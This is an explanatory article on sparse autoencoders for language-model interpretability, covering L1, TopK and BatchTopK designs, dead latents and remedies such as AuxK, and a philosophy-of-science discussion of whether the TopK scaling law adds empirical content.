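# TopK and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders and their scaling laws

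## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers use SAEs, mainly on language models, to study how trained networks compute their outputs. "Sparse" means that only a few directions are in use at a time, and SAE designs differ in how they keep that number small. The designs of 2023 added an L1 penalty to the training loss to discourage the SAE from using many directions. TopK, which researchers at OpenAI brought to language models in 2024, fixes the number for each input, and BatchTopK, which followed later that year, fixes the average over a batch of inputs. The OpenAI group found that the error of a TopK SAE follows a smooth formula in the number of directions it has learned and the number it may use at a time.

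### Activation vectors and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on vectors from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

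Many entries ("neurons") in such a vector are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an entry read on its own often has no clear meaning. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model learns more features than the layer has dimensions and gives each feature a direction in the space instead of its own entry. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so a reading along one picks up some of the others. The model can tolerate this if each feature is rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) takes superposition as its starting point.

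*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. When only one feature is on, the sign of h identifies it. Information is lost only when both are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently one time in a hundred, both are on one time in ten thousand.

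Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. The same survey describes two features that lie along perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and then rotates both by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are still perpendicular. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, the single neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and the researcher has to find the directions.

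### What an SAE computes

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper behind the scaling law, use as their baseline the design that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. It takes an activation vector x with d entries and passes it through n hidden units, called latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

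The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x to centre the data. Each of the n rows of W_enc is a direction that one latent detects, and multiplying by W_enc gives each latent a score for how far x points in that direction. The bias b_enc shifts each score up or down, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result is z, a list of n values, most of which should be zero. A latent is active if its value is above zero.

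The second line is the decoder. Each of the n columns of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column by the latent's value, sums the results, and adds back the offset to produce the reconstruction x̂. The columns form the dictionary, and n is the dictionary width, which is normally much larger than d. Experiments on GPT-2 Small have used widths from 3,072 to 24,576, which is 4 to 32 times the 768 dimensions of the activation vector.

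Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second is the L1 penalty. Since no latent value is negative, ||z||₁ is the sum of the latent values. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reducing this sum and reducing the reconstruction error.

Without the L1 penalty, an SAE wider than its input could copy the input through a dense mixture of latents, and there would be little reason to expect those latents to be more interpretable than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse dictionaries with one trained without the penalty. With the sparse dictionaries, they could push a language model towards a chosen output by editing fewer directions than with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the main axes of a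 dataset. The dictionary trained without the penalty did not reduce the number of directions they had to edit compared with PCA.

Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct. But that number stays the same under most small changes to the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training, whereas the sum of the latent values falls smoothly. However, halving every latent value and doubling every decoder column halves the sum without changing the reconstruction. SAE trainers usually prevent this by holding each decoder column at length one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes another fix, which multiplies each latent value by the length of its decoder column before summing.

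When this works, individual latents can be quite easy to interpret. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined responds mostly to apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token fell more than any other token's, as expected, since "s" often follows an apostrophe in English. Two other latents respond to apostrophes in different settings, such as "we'll" or "don't".

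### Measuring an SAE

L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. A low L0 means a sparse description.

Reconstruction error has no natural scale, so Gao and colleagues use a normalised MSE, which is the mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than predicting the average. They also centre each activation vector and scale it to unit length beforehand, so their figures describe the rescaled vectors.

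A reconstruction with a small error can still lose information the language model uses. To check for this, experimenters run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its next-token prediction loss, called the downstream loss. They often report it as "loss recovered", where 100% is the loss of the original model and 0% is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even poor reconstructions score well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations, recovers 98.2% by this measure, yet using its reconstructions raises GPT-4's loss to that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

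A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Up to 90% of latents died in their SAEs without countermeasures, and 7% died in their largest SAE with countermeasures. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation, raise the error, and leave the SAE with fewer usable directions than its nominal width n.

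Papers in this literature most often compare methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0. For a given width, a method's trade-off curve gives the lowest error it reaches at each L0, and a better method has a lower curve. Allowing more active latents lowers the error. With an L1 SAE, changing λ moves the SAE along the curve, so the experimenter traces the curve by training a series of SAEs with different values of λ. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found some measured curves that were non-monotonic in places, which they attributed to difficulties in training.

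### Two troubles with L1

The first trouble is practical. Someone who wants an SAE with an L0 of 32 can't work out the λ that will give it, and has to train several and see. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, list the coefficients they needed to bring one penalised design to an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 Small they were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, they were 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. Going from 16 active latents to 64 thus meant dividing the coefficient by 5 on one model and by 20 on the other. (The design was JumpReLU, which penalises the count of active latents and not their sum, but it needs the same kind of search.)

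The search also makes fair comparison harder. When two methods are compared at different values of L0, the one with more active latents has an unfair advantage. Bussmann and colleagues make this criticism of the JumpReLU paper, which used whichever SAEs in its series came closest to the target L0. Gao and colleagues wanted to compare designs at an L0 of exactly 128, so they had to estimate the error of the penalised designs by interpolating between SAEs with L0 values on either side of 128. In a study of how error changes with width, these problems recur at every width.

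The second trouble is shrinkage: the penalty makes active latents smaller than good reconstruction requires. One latent is enough to see it. Suppose the input lies exactly along the latent's decoder column, at strength g, and the latent takes the value a. The loss is (g − a)² + λa. Its derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = g − λ/2.

With g = 1 and λ = 1, the value that minimizes this loss is 1/2, although a value of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this example in the Gated paper. Reducing the value to 1/2 doesn't increase sparsity, since the latent is active either way. In this toy case every active latent loses the same amount, λ/2, so weak latents lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones, and a latent with g below λ/2 never activates. Statisticians have known about this effect since Tibshirani's 1996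 work on the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty.

The L1 penalty is meant to silence latents that should be off, but it also lowers the values of those that are on, and the single coefficient λ controls both effects. The ReLU has a related weakness, which the JumpReLU paper illustrates with a latent whose score is low, but not reliably negative, when its feature is absent. Lowering the bias b_enc stops the latent from activating in these cases, but it also reduces the score by the same amount when the feature is present.

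Shrinkage accounts for less of the L1 design's error than the simple example suggests. Rajamanoharan and colleagues confirmed in a one-layer language model that L1 reconstructions come out too small and that the bias grows with λ. They then took a trained L1 SAE, froze its directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved the SAE only a little, leaving most of the gap to their new design. They concluded that the new design had also learned better directions. Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then solved again for the latent values that minimise the error. In L1 SAEs the values rose on average, as expected from shrinkage, while in TopK SAEs they moved less and in no consistent direction. This correction also closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

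### From k-sparse autoencoders to BatchTopK

Makhzani and Frey (2013) had already fixed the number of active units in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked with images, mainly handwritten digits and photographs of toys, and wanted features that would help a classifier. They objected that existing sparsity methods combined several techniques and sometimes did not guarantee a sparse representation of each input. Their method kept the k largest hidden activations and set the rest to zero. On the digits, units learned small local pieces with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40. Training with k = 15 from the start produced dead units because a few units were selected early and kept being selected, so Makhzani and Frey began with k = 100 and lowered it gradually.

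Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues popularized SAEs for language models in 2023, and both groups used the L1 penalty. Four replacements followed in 2024. Gated SAEs, in April, split the encoder into one part that detects which latents are active and another that estimates their values, and applied the penalty only to the first part. At many of the model sites tested, they needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. In June, Gao and colleagues revived the k-sparse rule under the name TopK. JumpReLU, in July, gave each latent its own learned threshold and penalized L0 directly, using an approximate gradient for training. BatchTopK came in December and is still in use; *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE.

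| Design | What sets the number of active latents | Does a penalty act on latent values? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (2023) | λ, found by trial | Yes, on all of them |
| Gated (April 2024) | λ, found by trial | Only in the detecting part |
| TopK (June 2024) | k, for each input | No |
| JumpReLU (July 2024) | λ, found by trial | No, it acts on their number |
| BatchTopK (December 2024) | k, on average | No |

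Gated and JumpReLU SAEs dealt with shrinkage but still required a search over λ, while TopK and BatchTopK eliminated both problems. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues presented therefore came with two changes from the L1 design: a lower trade-off curve and a setting that directly sets the number of active latents. But every L1 SAE also has an L0, so L1 SAEs could have been sorted by that number after a long enough search over λ. Fixing the number of active latents may have revealed something about networks, or it may only have made an existing trade-off easier to control.

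## When a change of method adds new content

Philosophers of science have long argued about how to tell a real advance in a theory, such as Newton's mechanics, from a repair that only removes a difficulty. The change from the L1 penalty to TopK raises a similar question about a method for training neural networks, because researchers adopted TopK to remove known problems and then reported a new regularity in its terms.

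### Popper and Lakatos on repairs

Defenders of a theory can protect it from almost any unfavorable experiment. Popper (1934), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists four ways to do this: add a special assumption, change the definitions that connect the theory's terms to measurements, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist who drew the conclusion. These moves are all logically permissible, so Popper proposed a rule of conduct that scientists should accept an added assumption only if it makes the whole theory more testable, meaning that the theory rules out more than before. They may change definitions where that is useful, but they must then examine the result as if it were a new system. The rule about definitions is relevant to TopK, which replaces λ with k.

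Imre Lakatos revised Popper's standard in his 1970 essay *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He judged series of theories, in which each theory modifies the previous one and keeps its successes. A modification is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if experiments confirm at least some of the novel predictions. Lakatos called a modification degenerating if it fails either test. His examples include reinterpretations that remove a contradiction by changing the language without adding content.

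Lakatos also required a novel fact to be improbable, or even impossible, in light of earlier knowledge. Someone who knows that swan A is white may conclude that all swans are white and predict that swan B is white, but he did not count this as progress. His standard is hard for a scaling law to meet, because the law's most immediate predictions are about more SAEs of the same kind.

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether the predictions have to come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, the nineteenth-century writers Whewell and Herschel required predictive success, while Popper cared mainly that a theory made a risky prediction. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, uses two planets to show why success matters. Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's laws and the seven known planets. Adams and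 Leverrier worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to explain this, and astronomers found Neptune. Leverrier also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet closer to the Sun, which he called Vulcan. Both proposals had the same form and were testable, but Vulcan does not exist.

### Three senses of "ad hoc"

"Ad hoc" is Latin for "for this", and there is nothing wrong with a hypothesis that is ad hoc in this literal sense. Adams and Leverrier proposed Neptune specifically to explain Uranus's orbit. Lakatos distinguished and numbered three ways in which such a hypothesis can be bad.

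A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ if it has no new consequences. Worrall finds a nearly pure case in Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that close passes of a comet had caused catastrophes such as the parting of the Red Sea. Some cultures that kept good records at the time recorded no such catastrophes. Velikovsky proposed that these cultures had collective amnesia. His only evidence for which ones had forgotten was that they had no record of the catastrophes, so the proposal gave historians nothing further to check.

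A hypothesis is ad hoc₂ if it has new consequences but none of them turns out to be true. Vulcan belongs here.

A hypothesis is ad hoc₃ if it avoids both of these faults but is an isolated fix that does not come from the research programme's heuristic, Lakatos's term for the general plan researchers use to develop their theories. His example is Planck's 1900 formula for the radiation of hot bodies. Planck had long tried to prove an earlier law, and when measurements refuted it, he constructed a formula that fitted them. He thought the formula had only formal significance as long as it rested on a lucky intuition, so he began looking for its physical meaning the same day. The search led him to quantum theory, which gave the correct value of a physical constant.

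Much like Planck's formula, a scaling law fitted to SAE errors starts out as an accurate curve that needs an explanation. The floor, the part of the fitted error that does not fall with width, needs one even more, because it could be a term added only to make the curve fit.

Whether ad hoc₃ can be made precise is less clear. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler criticises the view that "ad hoc" means "without independent empirical support" and defends an account based on coherence instead.

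### The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction

The standard example in this debate comes from the physics of light. Physicists in the 1880s thought that light travels at speed c through a medium called the ether, and that the Earth moves through this medium at some speed v. In 1887 Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms of length L, and let mirrors return them. On the ether theory, the round trip takes

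t∥ = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

along the direction of motion and

t⊥ = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

across it. The first time is slightly longer, so turning the apparatus should shift the interference pattern where the two beams meet. Michelson and Morley did not find a shift of the expected size.

Lorentz and FitzGerald independently suggested that bodies shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). If L in the first formula shrinks by this factor, the two times become equal and the expected shift disappears. Popper gave this as his example of an unsatisfactory hypothesis because he thought it had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with the experiment. In Lakatos's numbering, that makes it ad hoc₁.

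Adolf Grünbaum replied in 1959 that the contraction was independently testable. His evidence was an experiment that Kennedy and Thorndike had published in 1932, in which the arms had different lengths, L₁ and L₂. With the contraction, the difference between the two times is

Δt = 2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)).

For equal arms this is zero at any speed, but for unequal arms it depends on v. The Earth's rotation and its motion around the Sun change v over the day and the year, so the contraction hypothesis had a consequence of its own, that the interference pattern should drift. Kennedy and Thorndike did not find the drift, so the hypothesis taken alone was false. Physicists could keep it only by also assuming that moving clocks and light sources slow down by the same factor.

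Giovanelli, in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, traces Grünbaum's defence to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had distinguished the contraction in Lorentz's theory from the one in Einstein's. One later objection to the defence is that the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment, with ideal apparatus, is only another version of Michelson and Morley's.

Popper conceded the point but replied that adhocness comes in degrees and that the contraction was still more ad hoc than Einstein's theory. Lakatos thought a single scale was not enough. He noted that FitzGerald's version was testable and that experiments by Trouton, Rayleigh and Brace soon refuted it, so it was ad hoc₂ but not ad hoc₁. Lorentz had already shown that the equations of electromagnetism keep their form under a certain change of coordinates. According to *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, he in effect had to assume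 the same of the laws governing matter, an assumption that generalises the contraction.

A critic can easily mistake a hypothesis whose consequences nobody has worked out yet for one that has none, as the contraction hypothesis shows. It would be just as rash to say that the TopK law has no content because it first appeared as a fit to one set of errors.

### Facts that went into the building of a theory

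Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if it was unexpected. Carrier (1988), in *On Novel Facts*, describes how Lakatos weakened this criterion by also admitting old facts that a theory explains in a new way. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a different criterion, now usually called use-novelty, which depends on whether a fact was used to construct the theory, not on when people learned it.

The best-known case is Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly, and astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory did not fully account for this. On Zahar's view, the motion still strongly supported Einstein's theory because it had played no role in the theory's design. Likewise, Bohr wanted to explain why atoms are stable, and his theory turned out to yield Balmer's long-known formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen.

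Worrall states the criterion in terms of adjustable constants. A scientist who uses a measurement to set a constant can learn the constant's value from it, given the theory, but can't also count it as support for the theory as a whole. He applies this to Mars, which periodically appears to stop and move backwards across the sky. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, added a smaller circle (an epicycle) to Mars's path and chose its size and speed to produce this motion. In Copernicus's system the motion follows directly from the Earth overtaking Mars. Both systems also correctly imply that Mars is brightest in the middle of its backward movement. Ptolemy's system therefore gets support only from the brightness, while Copernicus's gets it from both facts. Worrall asks how much support a modification gains rather than whether it is legitimate.

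The opposing view also has a respectable history. Lakatos cites Mill, who complained in 1843 that people gave hypotheses extra credit for predicting new facts, and Keynes, who argued that the probability of a theory on given evidence depends only on the theory and the evidence, not on how the theorist arrived at the theory.

Mill and Keynes seem right about dates, but Zahar's criterion does not depend on them. If Mars had shown a somewhat larger or smaller backward movement, a Ptolemaic astronomer could have adjusted the epicycle to match. Agreement with the observed movement was therefore close to guaranteed, so it would be odd to count it as a test the theory had passed.

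Fitted curves are a borderline case. A curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through three measurements whatever their values, but it isn't guaranteed to pass close to seventeen others. If it does, that is some evidence for the curve, even though the experimenter used all twenty measurements in the fit. A strict rule against used data would discard this evidence. But an experimenter who tried several formulas and kept the best has also used the data to choose the formula. The cleanest remedy is to fit the curve to some of the SAEs and use it to predict the errors of the rest.

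### Three readings of the TopK result

The most modest reading of the OpenAI result is that k is a reparametrization, which describes the same solutions with a different variable. Suppose E(n, k) is the lowest error for width n and k active latents, and a penalty with coefficient λ leads to k = g(n, λ) active latents. If both methods reach the same solutions, the error at a given λ is E(n, g(n, λ)), and a formula in n and k carries the same information as one in n and λ. L1 SAEs don't reach the same solutions, because their error is higher at equal L0. The reading is more plausible for penalties that don't cause shrinkage, such as the one in JumpReLU SAEs. Even a pure reparametrization might be useful. Lakatos pointed out that mathematically equivalent theories, such as Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's versions of quantum mechanics, can differ in the further research they suggest.

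On a more ambitious reading, the law adds empirical content about the activations. The lowest attainable error can't rise as n or k grows, whatever the activations are like, because a wider SAE can leave its extra latents unused and an SAE with a larger k can give its extra latents values close to zero. That part of the law therefore adds no empirical content, although training may fail to reach the lowest error. The shape of the decline isn't guaranteed in this way. If a layer used a fixed number of features, we might expect the error to fall until the dictionary included them all and then level off abruptly. A smooth law over the measured widths is evidence against a sharp bend in that range.

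On the remaining reading, k adds no content but is a better controlled variable, which lets researchers measure a regularity that was already there. Thermometry played a similar role for the gas laws. According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a fixed temperature, so an experimenter who lets the temperature drift will get scattered results and may miss the law. Studying how gases expand with heat also requires a temperature scale, and this is circular because nobody can check that mercury expands evenly with temperature without already having a way to measure temperature.

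Hasok Chang, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls this the problem of nomic measurement. One of his main cases is Victor Regnault, who in the 1840s required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well. If physicists then define temperature by the expansion of air, air expands evenly with temperature by definition, but it is still a discovery that other gases expand in nearly the same way.

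The parallel with SAEs is fairly close. Widening an L1 SAE at a fixed λ generally changes L0 as well, which mixes the effects of width and sparsity. With TopK, an experimenter can hold k at 32 and change only the width. However, researchers could already count active latents before TopK, so k is more a way to set sparsity, as a thermostat sets temperature, than a new way to measure it. As with air, a law's good fit to the SAEs that researchers used to obtain its constants is less impressive than its agreement with other SAEs.

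### Can these standards apply to a tool?

Lakatos would have objected to all this. He called it a category mistake to describe even a single theory as scientific, since only a series of theories can be progressive or degenerating. TopK is an activation function, not a theory, and no experiment could refute it.

In a note, Lakatos suggested extending the idea of progressive and degenerating shifts to any rational discussion, and he regarded his own earlier study of mathematics as an example. But it is simpler to apply the standards to the claims that researchers make with the tool, which do form a series. Researchers supposed that activations are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. When L1 SAEs reconstructed activations poorly, shrinkage was an explanation that researchers could check, and it accounted for only part of the error. The joint scaling law is a later claim in this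 series.

A tool can also have merits unrelated to any theory. Lakatos noted that Michelson received the 1907 Nobel Prize for his precision instruments and the measurements he made with them, and that the presentation speeches did not mention his experiment with Morley. TopK might likewise deserve its popularity even if the scaling law turned out to be a restatement.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the philosophy of science to interpretability more directly. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they distinguish explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from explanatory values, which are the properties scientists prize in practice. They want interpretability researchers to bring the two into line. They discuss explanations rather than changes of method, but the distinction applies well to SAEs. Researchers clearly prize low reconstruction error at a given L0, but it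 is much less clear that an SAE with lower error gives a truer description of the network.

### Four tests

The standards above suggest four questions to put to the TopK result.

1. Can tuned penalties reach the same solutions? If a patient search over λ produces SAEs with the same error at every L0, then TopK has changed only the control, as the reparametrization reading holds. This would not make the scaling law empty. A law about the network should hold for any method that finds good dictionaries, just as a gas law should hold whichever good thermometer the experimenter uses. A lasting gap would suggest that the law partly describes how TopK SAEs train.

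2. Does the law predict dictionaries and layers that played no part in the fit? Success at a width between two fitted widths is close to the case of swan B. A correct prediction far outside the fitted range, with all constants frozen, is riskier and so counts for more. For a new layer it matters whether the old constants still work or whether only the form of the equation carries over, since a flexible formula with fresh constants can fit many smooth curves.

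3. Do the law's parameters track independently measured properties of the activations? A constant that researchers can find only by fitting is in the same position as the size of Ptolemy's epicycle. Suppose that they could calculate the width exponent in advance, for instance from how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one principal component to the next. The exponent would then no longer be adjustable, and the law would no longer be ad hoc₃. This would be the best evidence for the reading on which the law adds content about networks.

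4. Do the gains appear on measures other than reconstruction? TopK SAEs train to minimise reconstruction error, so a low error is the result that their designers were aiming for. Better downstream loss is somewhat more informative, but it is also a fairly close relative of reconstruction error. Latents that are easier to interpret, or that give better control over the model's behaviour, would be stronger evidence because the training loss does not mention either. If such gains failed to appear, the law could still be a correct law of reconstruction error, but it would give little reason to think that larger dictionaries come closer to the features the model uses.

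## TopK: keeping the k largest latents

A TopK SAE has the same decoder as the L1 design, but its encoder keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, and its loss has no sparsity term.

### One training step

Gao and colleagues mostly trained on batches of 131,072 tokens. For each activation vector x in the batch, the encoder computes n scores, called pre-activations, one per latent:

a = W_enc(x − b_pre)

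It then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(a)

With five latents and k = 2, the scores (0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 0.7, 0.5) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). The surviving values pass through unchanged. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre as before, and the loss is just the squared error:

L = ||x − x̂||²

An optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the batch, and the training code then rescales every decoder column to length one. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, this prevents the optimiser from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the latents and enlarging the decoder columns. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so it doesn't need this step, but Gao and colleagues kept it because it lowered the error slightly.

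The formula omits the encoder bias b_enc because removing it did not change the final error, although training converged a little more slowly. Without the bias, TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by input. In the example, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would give the same result. The OpenAI code also applies a ReLU after the selection, but this rarely changes the result because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

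Fixing k at a small number also saves computation, since the decoder adds up only k columns and the gradients involve only k latents per token. In theory, this makes training up to six times more efficient. Most of the remaining computation is in the encoder, which still scores every latent.

Selecting by score is a shortcut. The k columns that would reconstruct x best are hard to find, and a latent can score highly only because its direction overlaps with others that are really present. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which the shortcut works. Suppose that x is an exact sum of k columns of length one with strengths z₁ ≥ … ≥ z_k > 0, and that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two columns in the dictionary. The k highest scores belong to the right columns if

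kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁).

With equal strengths and k = 32, this requires an overlap of at most 1/64, or about 0.016. But with n = 32,768 directions in the d = 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, a standard bound shows that the largest overlap must be at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), or about 0.036. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover dictionaries of this size. TopK may still select the right latents on most inputs, since the condition allows for the worst case, but only experiments can show whether it does.

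### Which latents learn

Write e = x − x̂ for the residual, the part of x that the reconstruction misses. If latent i is among the k selected, with encoder row w_i and decoder column d_i, its gradients are

∂L/∂d_i = −2 z_i e

∂L/∂w_i = −2 (e · d_i)(x − b_pre).

A training step moves the column towards the residual. It also raises the latent's score on x if the residual still points along the column, and lowers it if the residual points the other way.

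If latent i is not selected, its value is zero and a small change in its weights leaves it at zero, so both gradients are zero. Each latent therefore learns only from the tokens on which it is active. A latent that is not active on any token receives no gradient and stays inactive unless changes elsewhere in the SAE happen to reactivate it.

L1 latents can die too, if their scores are negative on every input. With TopK, even a latent with positive scores can die if it never ranks among the top k, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point out in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*.

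Large dictionaries make this more likely. If two million latents were used equally often with k = 32, each would be active on about one token in 65,000, or two tokens per batch. Gao and colleagues found the death rates of up to 90% mentioned earlier in SAEs of this size, which they trained on GPT-2 Small without any remedy for dead latents.

### Tied initialisation and AuxK

Two remedies account for most of the improvement. One is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the direction it writes. The two directions can diverge during training. Gao and colleagues don't explain why this initialisation helps. A plausible reason is that if the directions started out unrelated, a selected latent would be about as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, and the gradient would often lower its score until it dropped out of the top k.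 When the directions match, a selected latent adds something that x contains. The initialisation also lowered the final error substantially.

The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from. On each input, the training code takes the dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512 of them) and decodes them into a vector ê. Their task is to reconstruct the residual e that the live latents left behind. The full loss is

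||x − x̂||² + α||e − ê||²,

where α is typically 1/32. As *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains for its own version of AuxK, the code holds e fixed in the second term, so the gradient reaches only the dead latents and their decoder columns. A dead latent can thus move towards a direction that the reconstruction often lacks. Once its score is high enough to enter the top k, it learns from the main loss like any other latent.

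AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute because the encoder has already computed the scores, and the results are not very sensitive to the number 512 or the weight 1/32. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents generally rose early in training and then fell. Even with both, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead, or about 1.1 million. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train that SAE to convergence.

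Later work has adapted AuxK. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for instance, pools latents from several layers of a model and makes one selection from the pool. Its auxiliary loss selects from the dead latents in the same way.

AuxK works less well when k is very small. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that SAEs with lower k took much longer to clear their dead latents, and that some never did. In those SAEs, width had no measurable effect on the validation loss, possibly because the extra latents were dead. Anyone who studies how error changes with width has to rule this out, since the curve could level off simply because the added latents never activate.

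The number of dead latents also depends on how long the experimenter waits for a latent to activate before counting it as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, found that the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. These latents activated occasionally, but much less often than the cut-off required.

### Why the remedies fail on some models

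The same TopK recipe can work on one model and fail on another. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. They traced the difference to the average activation vector μ. When the biases start at zero, a latent's first scores are

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The term w · μ is the same for every input. If μ is large compared with the variation between inputs, this term largely determines, before training begins, how often the latent will be active. Latents that point away from μ have negative scores on every input, while the k latents best aligned with μ are active on nearly all of them. The remaining latents with positive scores rarely or never reach the top k.

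Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector. For large γ, they estimate the share of latents that are dead at the start as

P ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C depends only on the number of inputs in the test (about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs). With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is about 2.42. For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, the formula predicts that 98% of latents are dead before training, which matches the measured figure. For a layer of the protein model ESM3 with a γ of about 8, it predicts 97%, but the measured figure was 83%. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and it overestimates the share of dead latents when some inputs lie unusually far from the average. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation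 between γ and the initial death rate was still 0.89.

Training revives some of these latents. In experiments on artificial data with γ = 20, latents with positive scores returned within about 200,000 steps as the live latents' scores fell. Latents with only negative scores could return only once b_pre moved towards μ, and they never returned when the experimenters froze b_pre. AuxK can't revive them either, because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents' scores. It instead keeps other latents' scores from falling below zero while the live latents' scores are falling. This explains why AuxK makes a large difference at moderate γ and much less at high γ, where most of the dead latents had negative scores from the start.

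A simpler solution is to start b_pre at the centre of the data, which removes w · μ immediately. On the ESM3 layer, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training with no remedy and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with a centred start. The OpenAI recipe already did this by setting b_pre to the geometric median of a sample of activations, a kind of average that extreme values affect little. This step may have contributed little to the recipe's success on GPT-2, since GPT-2's γ is below 1.

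Centring the activations does not always prevent dead latents. In an autoencoder trained on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, about 58% of latents were still dead after training because 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and only latents aligned with those directions reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction solved the problem. Researchers testing a scaling law on a new model may therefore need to change the preprocessing before they can compare its n with the n used for GPT-2.

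### TopK against other designs

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three alternatives by plotting normalised MSE against L0 for SAEs with 32,768 latents. The alternatives were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, Gated SAEs, and ProLU SAEs, which Glen Taggart had proposed earlier in 2024. ProLU is the same function as JumpReLU, but the ProLU SAEs in this comparison used an L1 penalty. At the same L0, TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU, and similar error to Gated.

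The comparison with the competing methods seems fair. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five penalty coefficients with ReLU, and similar ranges with the other two. They did much the same for GPT-4. Dead latents don't explain the gap, because the competing SAEs had about as few as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. Shrinkage explains part of it, as the experiment with re-solved latent values showed.

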